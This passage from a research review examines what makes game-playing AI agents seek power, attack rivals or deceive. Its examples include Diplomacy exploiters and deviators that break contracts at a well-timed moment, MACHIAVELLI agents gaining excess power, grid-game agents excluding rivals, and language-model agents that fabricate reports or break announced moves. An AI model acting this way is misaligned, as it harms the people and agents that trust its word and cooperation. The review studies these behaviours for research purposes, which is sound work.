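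They then tested whether this peace could survive an attacker. Their exploiter at first played exactly like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other powers had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for standard no-press Diplomacy. When it had captured more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disbanded its armies and collected points. A single exploiter gained points at the others' expense. With two, the measured gain was smaller, partly because they had to share the map and partly because the measure counted only the less successful one. Each set of exploiters played only one game, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the victims' conduct is easier to interpret. They disbanded units beside openly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a defence and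 kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attack began.

Conquest therefore still raised a player's score under a rule meant to discourage it. Peace depended on the other players as well as on the scoring rule, and the GPT-4 agents could keep the peace only because no player attacked.

Later work has used the game for other purposes. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, ran it with newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, but combined the results with those from other games into general scores for skills such as team collaboration. One can't tell from them whether the newer models disarmed more or defended themselves better. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used Gemma 4 31B for all seven players in four-year games. Welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages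 than when they exchanged random ones or none. Mukobi and colleagues had also found that welfare tended to be higher with more rounds of messages.

Mohammed and colleagues were studying translation, so in some games they had three powers use a different language from the other four, with a translation model passing messages between the two groups. The translations sometimes turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors had more clashes between units (a correlation of 0.34), but welfare was barely lower. The payoff was the same in all these games, so it cannot explain why some had more clashes than others.

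### Points and conduct in text games

In Diplomacy the score is closely tied to land. Alexander Pan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to study goals less closely tied to power. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points and achievements. Labels on the scenes record deception, killing, theft and other violations, as well as harm to other characters' well-being. They also record gains in power, which the benchmark divides into physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence.

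In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on ten of the thirty test games, chosen because they had the most varied ethical content. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for each game, with the game's points as the reward. They also tested Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience", in which a classifier rates each available action for immorality, harm and power-seeking during training. If a rating passes a threshold, the training process subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value. The language-model agents used Llama 2 7B, with and without a prompt encouraging ethical behaviour.

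In the table, points are a percentage of those available. Power and violations are scaled so that an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained on points with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on points, steered at half strength | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Trained on points, steered at full strength | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
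| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 101 | 104 |
| Llama 2 with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |

The agent trained only on points earned well over twice as many as the random agent and scored 64% higher on power. Adding the conscience removed about nine tenths of that excess power and lowered the agent's points by only 7%. Most of the power-seeking was therefore unnecessary for a good score, but the original reward gave the agent no reason to avoid it. Longer playthroughs could account for part of the excess, since the benchmark adds up power over a whole playthrough and an agent that stays in the story longer has more chances to gain it. But the agent with a conscience got far enough to earn nearly as many points, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation.

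Steering was Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, and it works after training is over. Their classifiers estimate which actions involve a given kind of conduct, such as deception, and the agent then picks an action a with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

where P_RL comes from the trained agent, P_attribute comes from the classifiers, and α sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0.5, power and violations fell to about the random agent's level, but the agent lost almost half its points. The difference from the conscience probably arises because an agent penalised during training can look for another route to a high score, while steering pushes a finished agent off the only route it has learned. The size of the trade-off between points and conduct thus depends on when the developer intervenes.

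Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agents that had a conscience in the opposite direction, towards violations. Deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the level of the agents trained only on points. Agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, which Mujtaba and colleagues attributed to the menus of actions, where a lie is often the milder alternative to violence.

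Llama 2's low power score is weak evidence of restraint. It earned barely more points than the random agent, so it may not have known how to succeed in the games. Newer models make a better test. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, the page for a new implementation of the benchmark, lists results from June 2026 on all thirty test games, again with the random agent at 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 134 for achievements, 99 for power and 92 for violations. On the same measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86, 94 and 95, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, scored 122, 101 and 93. Sonnet 4.6 made more progress than the random agent without gaining more power, unlike the agents trained on points. However, those agents unlocked about twice as many achievements as the random agent on their ten games, so they were also much more successful at what they were trained to do.

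The newer results have practical limits. Each model played each game only once, according to *porting machiavelli to inspect*, a post by the programmer who wrote the new version. The prompt shows the current scene but none of the story so far, which makes it hard for a model to carry out a long plan, including one to gain power. The programmer was surprised by how often the models' conduct was no better than chance.

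The labels, which were written by language models, are also imperfect. They correlate well with human judgements overall, but some are odd. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested an automatic detector of misaligned behaviour, found a scene where the power label penalises taking an afternoon nap but not posing as a rich guest to get past a list. More generally, the benchmark counts any gain in money or influence as a gain in power. A character who earns a wage to buy a train ticket gains power by this measure, even if the story requires the ticket. The total therefore mixes power-seeking with ordinary progress through the game.

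### Is the score the source?

If an agent behaves differently when the scoring rule changes, the score influences its behavior. This reveals little about what else shaped the agent, because any competent agent would adjust to pursue the new score. It is more informative to check whether the agent stops seeking power when power no longer raises its score.

Agents trained by reward do not always stop seeking power when their score no longer requires it. In MACHIAVELLI, the agents trained on points sought far more power than the points required. The exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy is an even clearer case. Its conquering policy had learned under the standard rules and could not take the new ones into account, so Mukobi and colleagues had to program when it would stop conquering and start collecting points.

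Language models can respond to a new objective as soon as they read it. When Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, told models running a computer system to seek power, their test detected power-seeking every time. Overall estimates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. Yet language models do not always maximise the score a prompt gives them. GPT-4 was too peaceful for standard Diplomacy and too trusting for the welfare version, where defending its centres would have earned it more points. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents considered other agents' payoffs in their reasoning. It modelled their behaviour with a formula that adds the others' payoffs to the agent's own and subtracts a penalty for acting differently from them. Among agents in similar positions, the weight on the others' payoffs tended to drift towards the point where each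 agent in effect maximised the group's total. No one had told the agents to do this, so the tendency must have come from their earlier training.

Both human text and rewards can shape a language model that is given reward training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it trained on press Diplomacy. The reward added a point for each supply centre gained and subtracted one for each lost, with a small bonus for holding more centres than at the start and a tiny one for sending messages. Training included no penalty for straying from the original model. They found that rewarded behaviour spread to similar actions that earned nothing. The model also played Napoleon, using royal titles, and how much it did so changed during training, although the reward did not depend on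 it. The persona presumably came from human text, but the reward may have affected how often the model used it.

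## How scarcity, punishment and repeated contact shape conflict

An experimenter can also keep the reward fixed and change the agent's environment. Researchers at DeepMind ran two clear experiments of this kind in 2017, using small grid games and agents that began by moving at random. The agents had no human games to imitate, so human data cannot explain what they learned.

### When cooperation is a skill

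Game theorists often describe a conflict of interest with a small table. Two players each cooperate or defect, and a player then receives one of four payoffs: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if

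R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than taking turns at exploiting each other. The last is that players still have a reason to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear of being the only one to cooperate if P > S. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, players have both reasons.

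In a table like this, defecting is a single choice that takes no skill. An agent on a map has to learn how to attack, over many steps and with only a partial view of the game. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, a game of many steps in which whole policies count as cooperating or defecting. To find out whether a game qualified, they played peaceful and aggressive policies against each other in every pairing and checked whether the average scores met the conditions above.

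### Fighting over apples

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back some time after a player takes it. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Firing earns no points and being hit loses none, so the beam is useful only for having the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

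Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were on the map. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or absences were longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's firing rate were almost always increases.

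An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every five steps and must stop picking for ten steps to line up a shot. If the map also produces one apple every five steps, two players who share it equally each get one every ten steps, so the shooter gives up one apple to attack. If the rival is then removed for 25 steps, the shooter collects five apples in that time instead of 2.5 and comes out ahead. If the rival is removed for only five steps, the shooter gains half an apple, which is less than the one it gave up. If the map produces two apples every five steps, both players can already pick at their maximum rate, so removing one doesn't help the other.

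Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed motivates players to be aggressive because they could take all the apples. Fear does too, because a player who never fires at an aggressive rival never gets the map to itself, whereas two aggressive players keep removing each other, so each has some time alone.

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher discount factor) fired more, probably because a hit brings no reward until later. But even they stayed peaceful when apples grew back faster than one player could pick them. Agents that learned from more stored experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues think this is because extra practice helps more with dodging than with aiming. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive, since hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn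 than picking apples.

In a second game, Wolfpack, larger networks made agents more cooperative, so the last result does not show that more capable agents are more aggressive in general. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Larger networks favored cooperation in this game because hunting together requires coordinating with a partner, whom a lone wolf can ignore.

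In both games, a larger network helped agents learn the harder skill, which was attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. This supports LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to dominate, but it also means that a more capable agent may be more dangerous in a world that resembles Gathering. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the effect of size may not extend to modern systems.

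### Taking over the commons

Apples in Gathering always grow back, no matter how many the players pick. In the game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), regrowth depends on how many apples are left nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples close by has a 10% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero, so a patch that the players strip bare stays bare until the game restarts. As in Gathering, the agents earn points only for apples and have a beam, which here removes another player for 25 steps.

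An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples without destroying its supply. Groups on a larger map went through three stages. For about 900 games, the agents learned to head for dense patches and stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them no benefit. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map of apples, and at the worst point they collected fewer than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about the 1,500th game, they discovered that removing a rival with the beam when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and over time they attacked even when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because at any moment some agents were out of the game. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents exhausted the apples much more often.

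The reward and the rules stayed the same throughout this training. The agents' growing skill made apples scarce, and scarcity made attacks worthwhile. The agents' peaceful behavior early in training therefore did not predict what they would do later.

Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and kept its apples growing, while the other eleven stripped the apples from most of the rest of the map. The armed agent roamed less than the others and collected more. It dominated by excluding them, although it received no reward for holding territory.

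The shape of the map determined how far agents could exclude each other. On four maps where every agent had a beam, Perolat and colleagues compared regions with a single entrance to regions with several entrances or no walls. Rewards were most unequal where agents had only one entrance to guard. The first agent to learn to hold a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was more fertile.

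Perolat and colleagues also estimated what each agent stood to gain by using the beam. Late in training, an agent did better if it used the beam, no matter how many others did. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents didn't use it. Each agent therefore had a reason to attack, even though the group would have done better with fewer attackers.

The results of these experiments still depend on the reward. If apples earned nothing, the players would have nothing to fight over, and if each player in Gathering also scored for its rival's apples, it would have little reason to shoot. In the commons game, sharing all the points might not end the attacks, because removing some players could still help the group unless it learned to pick more slowly. The experiments show how the same reward for apples leads to peace on one map and to attacks on another.

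### Contracts that Diplomacy agents can break

The agents in these grid games could attack but could not make promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added promises to Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. They started with agents for the no-press game, in which players cannot communicate, that had been trained by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Unlike Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that converses in English, these agents exchange formal contracts that cover only the next turn.

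Kramár and colleagues used two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, two players agree not to enter provinces where the other has units, not to enter or stay in supply centres the other owns, and not to help anyone else do so. The second kind fixes every move that both players will make, and each player can settle on only one such contract per turn. An agent judges a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it and estimating each side's chance of winning from the position that results. Among contracts that fix moves, it looks for a high value of

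(d₁ − b₁) × (d₂ − b₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract and b₁ and b₂ are their chances without it. This product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, favours balanced deals. If each side gains five percentage points the product is 25, but if one gains nine and the other gains one, it is only 9.

Kramár and colleagues first had agents make contracts that they could not break. With peace contracts, negotiating agents won up to 56% more often than agents that played equally well but could not communicate. With contracts that fixed moves, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often. Each negotiator's advantage grew as more of the other agents negotiated.

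Promises in real Diplomacy are not binding, so Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents they called deviators. A simple deviator agrees to contracts and then picks its move as if it hadn't. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it if doing so beats every honest move. Both kinds beat the honest negotiators, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

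These are broken promises, but it is less clear that they are deception. A deviator is closer to an opportunist than to a liar, because it negotiates exactly as an honest agent does and decides whether to keep a contract only when it chooses its move. When it agrees to a contract, it has no plan to break it. Its partner still ends up with a false belief, and the people who programmed a conditional deviator knew that it would exploit that belief.

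### What punishment changes

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent refuses all further contracts with a player who has broken one. This shunning greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other type, a sanctioning agent, also turns against the offender. For the rest of the game it chooses the moves that maximise

its own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning

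with α set to 1, so that hurting the offender matters as much as helping itself. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

A deviator that breaks a contract whenever this looks slightly profitable provokes punishment early in the game, so Kramár and colleagues built one that could wait for a better moment. This learned deviator keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate is below another. After that, it behaves like a conditional deviator. Kramár and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds against six sanctioning agents, running more than 40,000 games for each combination, and kept the one that won most often. The table shows the learned deviator's results.

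| Learned deviator against six sanctioning agents | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix moves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Without punishment, the agent won two or three times as often as its rivals. Punishment cut its advantage to 1 or 2% and made it keep nearly all its promises. The learned deviator had the same aim as the others, to win, but its neighbours responded differently. It won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, a high rate with seven players. However, it chose when to break contracts, so this figure doesn't measure how much the breach itself contributed.

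Kramár and colleagues were struck by how closely the agents resembled human players, who sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. The agents' moves came partly from human games, but the timing of the breach didn't, because the researchers selected the thresholds by win rate alone. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards a late breach whoever is playing. This is good evidence that the environment can produce a human-looking betrayal without the agents imitating human betrayals.

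The weak point of this result is that Kramár and colleagues programmed the sanctioning agents to retaliate, whereas agents in the commons game learned on their own that attacking benefited them. Retaliation puts an agent at a serious disadvantage when breaches are common, and an agent that aimed only to win might stop retaliating or start breaking contracts itself. According to Kramár and colleagues, a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite at one. Sanctions are also a form of dominance, since a sanctioning agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to reduce another's. Play stays mostly peaceful only because agents so rarely carry out the threat.

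### Meeting the same players again

In these experiments, agents did not punish a player for what it had done in an earlier game. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the work for general readers, suggests that agents might stay honest more reliably if they met over many games or kept track of one another's reputations. In theory, repeated contact can sustain cooperation because a player who cheats can expect others to punish it later.

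The results for language models are uneven. In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Shi (2026) put groups of five models through ten rounds of six classic games, with the payoffs written in the prompt. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. It then saw every model's move and rated how much it trusted each of the others. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, uses the same sequence of plan, announcement and move. The private plan gives some evidence of what the model intended when it made its announcement.

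One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In groups made up only of Claude Opus 4.6, every player did something other than what it had announced in the first round. Only 6% did so in the second round, and in later rounds the rate was between 12% and 28%. In groups of GPT-5.2, the rate was between 90% and 100% in every round. Both models faced the same payoffs and number of rounds, so the difference must come from the models.

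Repetition could also lead agents to break their word more often. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone benefits if somebody makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and more than 30% from the middle rounds onwards. Few of these breaches were planned. Typically, the model announced that it would volunteer, saw that others had offered too, and backed out. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, its private plan already included almost all of its breaches.

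Comparing these figures with those from single-round games doesn't show the effect of repetition. Shi reports that models broke 56.6% of promises in single-round games, but the experimenters had assigned those promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also counts any mismatch between announcement and action as a lie. A model that breaks a promise it didn't choose to make may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

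Repeated contact can fail to protect a player in a mixed group, where agents run on different models. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it earned an average of 0.02 points a round while they earned 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. In mixed groups, exploited agents also reported growing trust in the models that were exploiting them. Unlike the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy, a diner cannot punish one particular player, because ordering the expensive dish raises everybody's bill.

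### A settlement running short

Shi also tested language models without a table of payoffs, in a simulation that Shi, Zhang and colleagues present in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Four GPT-5.4 agents, set to low reasoning effort, live around a settlement that starts with ten units of food and eight of water and uses one of each per round. If either runs out, the settlement dies. A game lasts ten rounds, so the agents must bring in more water to survive. They can move between four regions, gather supplies, deposit them or stay put, and they see only what happens in their own region. Before acting, each agent writes a private plan and may send one public and one private message. The prompts never mention deception, honesty or strategy.

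The agents had different goals. Aligned agents were told to "Ensure settlement survival," while competitive agents had to finish with more resources than anyone else. The mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that had to visit every region. Shi ran fifty games with each kind of group.

| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
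| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |

The first row seems to show that agents with a shared goal deceive each other most. The gap is wider in the third row, which counts deceptive messages per opportunity to send one, because competitive agents sent about half as many messages as aligned ones. But both rows depend on what Shi counted as deception. Shi used fixed rules to compare each message with what the sender had seen for itself, and counted the message as deceptive if it made something up, denied that anything notable had happened when something had, or described a large find in vague terms. An agent that correctly passed on another agent's news about a region it had never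 visited was therefore counted as fabricating. Aligned agents talk more and so may have more news to pass on, which could account for part of their high rate.

Unlike the message figures, the last two rows can count silence as deception. For these rows, a language model compared each agent's private plan with what the agent then communicated, so keeping quiet counted as planned deception if the agent had planned to withhold information. Among competitive agents, 92.9% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. The order changes when we add planned and unplanned deception together, with deception in 30.8% of agent-rounds for competitive agents, 24.85% for aligned agents and 22.35% for mixed groups.

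Neither count matches deception in the sense of causing a false belief for one's own advantage. An agent that keeps quiet about a find may leave others ignorant without making them believe anything false. Most of the aligned agents' false reports had no basis in their plans and brought them no obvious benefit. Shi hypothesizes that the model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible statements, and that agents that communicate more do this more often. If so, the headline figure of 28.65% reflects unreliable reporting more than a struggle for advantage.

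The competitive agents also spent 71% of their actions gathering, against 56% for aligned agents, and deposited supplies about half as often. Three of their fifty settlements died, while every settlement in the other two conditions survived. The model and the world were the same in all three conditions, so the hoarding was an effect of the stated goal. A single sentence led the agents to hoard supplies from a community they depended on.

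The evidence about scarcity is weaker. In every condition, fabrication rose from between 5% and 15% of messages in the first round to between 31% and 41% in the last. Supplies fell over the same period, but threats also became more frequent, the end of the game approached, and agents had probably heard more second-hand news. Shi did not vary the settlement's supplies separately, and says it is impossible to tell from the experiment which of these changes mattered. Leibo and colleagues could attribute attacks to scarcity because they set the supply of apples themselves.

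Other simulations have found agents deceiving without being told to. *Four Bridges* (2026) lists several from 2026, including long-running ones and a game in which agents with hidden roles choose whether to defect. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found agents lying about whether they intended to cooperate, even in cooperative games. It also cites 2024 work by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a limited resource, much as the agents in the commons game did. Talking to one another was critical to sustaining that resource, whereas Perolat's agents, which could only shoot, preserved theirs by removing one another.

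## What agents take from human games in StarCraft and no-press Diplomacy

The apple-picking agents learned to attack and exclude each other without seeing a person play. Larger games are much harder to learn when an agent starts from random moves, so developers usually start with records of human games. An agent may pick up human habits of expansion and attack from these records, along with skill. Researchers have trained agents for StarCraft and no-press Diplomacy both with and without human records, and have varied how closely an agent must keep to human play.

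### How AlphaStar used human replays

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for two-player StarCraft II. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a match takes thousands of steps, so new strategies are hard to find by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse if it builds a few aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them, and training will discourage it from building more long before it could learn.

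AlphaStar's training began with imitation learning, in which a network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of the rankings. Vinyals and colleagues also summarized the player's strategy in each recording by listing the first 20 units and buildings and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network could take such a summary as input and play accordingly. A further round of imitation used 16,000 games won by much stronger players.

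Reinforcement learning then raised the agent's win rate. The main reward depended only on the match result, but human games still affected training. Training penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, and in some games it gave the agent extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn at random from the human records.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents in what they called a league. Its main agents played against themselves and against saved versions of every agent in the league, most often the ones that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters were periodically reset to the imitator's parameters, so human play kept re-entering the league. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players. On the public StarCraft server, the final agents ranked above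 99.8% of human players, while the imitator without league training ranked above 84%.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what human data contributed by running smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. The table gives Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players and 0 for a bot that never acts.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
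| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitator's policy | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |

Without human data, the agent was far weaker than the game's built-in Very Easy opponent, which rated 418. When human data served only as a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation. The penalty added another 380 points. Without the penalty, the agent may have lost many human strategies before it learned when they work.

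These ratings measure skill, so they don't show whether the agent without human data was any less prone to expand. An agent that loses to the Very Easy opponent may hold little territory because it never learned to run a base. Human knowledge can also enter through rewards instead of replays. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2 relied on rewards its developers had written by hand.

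AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, but it didn't seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attributed this to the human play it had learned from. If they are right, imitation can make an agent leave an advantage unused. Their evidence is the judgement of a professional player who worked with the team, so it is suggestive at best.

### Are extra bases copied?

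StarCraft players expand by building new bases beside untouched minerals. They have a strong economic reason to do this, because the minerals at a base run out and only so many workers can usefully mine them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base costs 400 minerals and adds 200 a minute to its owner's income. It pays for itself in two minutes and returns several times its cost over a ten-minute game. But an opponent who spends 400 minerals on soldiers instead has the larger army during those two minutes and may attack.

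Expansion is therefore useful but not compulsory. A player can try to win from a single base, for example with a cannon rush, where the player builds gun turrets next to the enemy's base at the start of the game. Vinyals and colleagues trained some of their test opponents to follow such plans.

AlphaStar had the chance to copy expansion, since it began by imitating people who expand. The reward for following a human strategy could have strengthened the habit, because the summary of that strategy includes the first 20 things a player builds, and an early second base might be among them. The reward is less likely to have encouraged later bases, because the rest of the summary covers only which kinds of buildings appeared, and a third base adds no new kind.

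Some evidence suggests that the final agents were not simply copying humans. They had trained for weeks on wins and losses, they played their public matches without a strategy summary to follow, and the mix of units they built had changed during training. If building extra bases had been losing them games, training would have tended to weaken the habit, although the penalty for departing from human play would have slowed this.

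AlphaStar most likely copied expansion from people and kept it because it helped win games. We can't conclude that it discovered expansion independently, because the only agent trained without human data barely learned to play. Vinyals and colleagues also report which units their agents built but not how many bases, so this explanation is still a guess. A researcher could test it by training an agent to imitate only people who stayed on one base, then applying reinforcement learning. If the agent added bases despite the penalty for departing from the play it had imitated, the cause would be the economic benefit of expanding. If it kept adding bases in a version of the game where minerals never ran out and one base could use any number of workers, habit would be the better explanation.

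### Imitating Diplomacy players

In Diplomacy, researchers can also measure how an agent treats players who might be its allies. For *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected 156,468 human games and trained a network called DipNet to predict the players' orders. About 40% of the games ended with an outright winner, so the data included many examples of conquest. DipNet's inputs include the board and everyone's orders from the previous turn, which often show who is working with whom. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the orders the player had already issued to other units.

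Paquette and colleagues then trained a second version further by self-play. Its reward averaged two scores. The first added a point for each centre gained and subtracted one for each centre lost. The second gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided them in proportion to the centres each player held.

To compare the two versions, they measured what share of a player's support orders went to another power's units, and what share of those orders were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. Multiplying the two gives the share of all support orders that helped another power.

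| Player | Supports given to another power | Effective share of these | Effective help as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| People, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.75% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.48% |

Self-play cut effective help by about a third, even though the agent offered support to others more often. The two versions had similar ratings in a mixed tournament, so self-play didn't make the agent clearly stronger. Paquette and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement learning also fails to find cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward could be partly responsible too, because the agent received it immediately for capturing a centre, whereas helping a neighbour brings a benefit later, if at all. Self-play and this reward began together,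 so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The imitator had apparently learned from human games to base its support for other powers partly on what they had just done. When Paquette and colleagues removed the previous turn's orders from its input, the effective share of that support fell from 10.2% to 7.5%.

SearchBot, the agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combines planning with a model that imitates human players. On each turn, the model lists the moves that above-average players would be most likely to make for each power. SearchBot estimates the result of a combination of these moves by having the model play the next few turns for every power. It then looks for an equilibrium between the powers' choices by regret matching, which repeatedly shifts probability towards moves with positive regret, meaning those that would have done better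 than the choices made so far. If three moves have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the next round uses them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

In this design, the agent learns from human play which moves to consider and what to expect afterwards, then chooses among those moves based on the payoff. SearchBot averaged 26.6% of the prize in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, where an average player gets one seventh, or 14.3%. A planner that maximises its score among human-like moves can do much better than the people it learned from.

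Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, commented on seven of SearchBot's games. In one, SearchBot played France and kept attacking Germany when it should have helped stop another player from reaching 18 centres. SearchBot lost, and Goff blamed "AI greed" and suspected a fault in the reward. The attack is informative because it seems to have cost the agent points.

SearchBot's behavior may have more ordinary causes than greed. It considers only a small sample of moves, and late in a game, when players have many units, the sample may contain nothing that would stop the leader. The researchers confirmed that this had happened in some positions. The network's only inputs are the board and the most recent orders, so it may also be poor at predicting how a power will behave after an attack. Goff found the opposite mistake in another game, where SearchBot, playing Austria, missed a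 winning capture four turns in a row. Greed could explain why SearchBot overlooked a peace it needed but not why it missed a win, so bad planning seems to be a better explanation for the two mistakes together.

### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. DORA starts with two untrained networks, one that estimates each player's score from a position and one that proposes moves. In every position of a self-play game, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves and plays its own move from that equilibrium. Both networks then learn from the result. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves, and a support order may be useless unless another order matches it, so DORA also tries small changes to moves that already look promising.

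They first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and the target of 18 centres. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played a total of 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is the harder side.

DORA trained without human games or extra points for taking centres along the way. It began with random moves and learned to conquer half the map against some of the best players in the world. This is the clearest evidence from either game that an agent can learn conquest without a human example. It also shows that strategy games don't always require human replays, and that AlphaStar depended on them because StarCraft is hard to explore.

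DORA was less successful with seven players. One DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%, both below the equal share of 14.3%. A lone agent fell below that share even when the other six were copies of a DORA that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. It averaged 7.5%, and with the roles reversed the average was 3.2%.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by noting that the game has several equilibria. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Austria has one in Bohemia, and both would gain if Germany lost Munich. France can attack with Austria's support, or Austria can attack with France's. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. If both attack, their armies block each other, and if both support, neither army moves. Agents that train together settle on one arrangement, and an agent trained separately may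 have settled on another.

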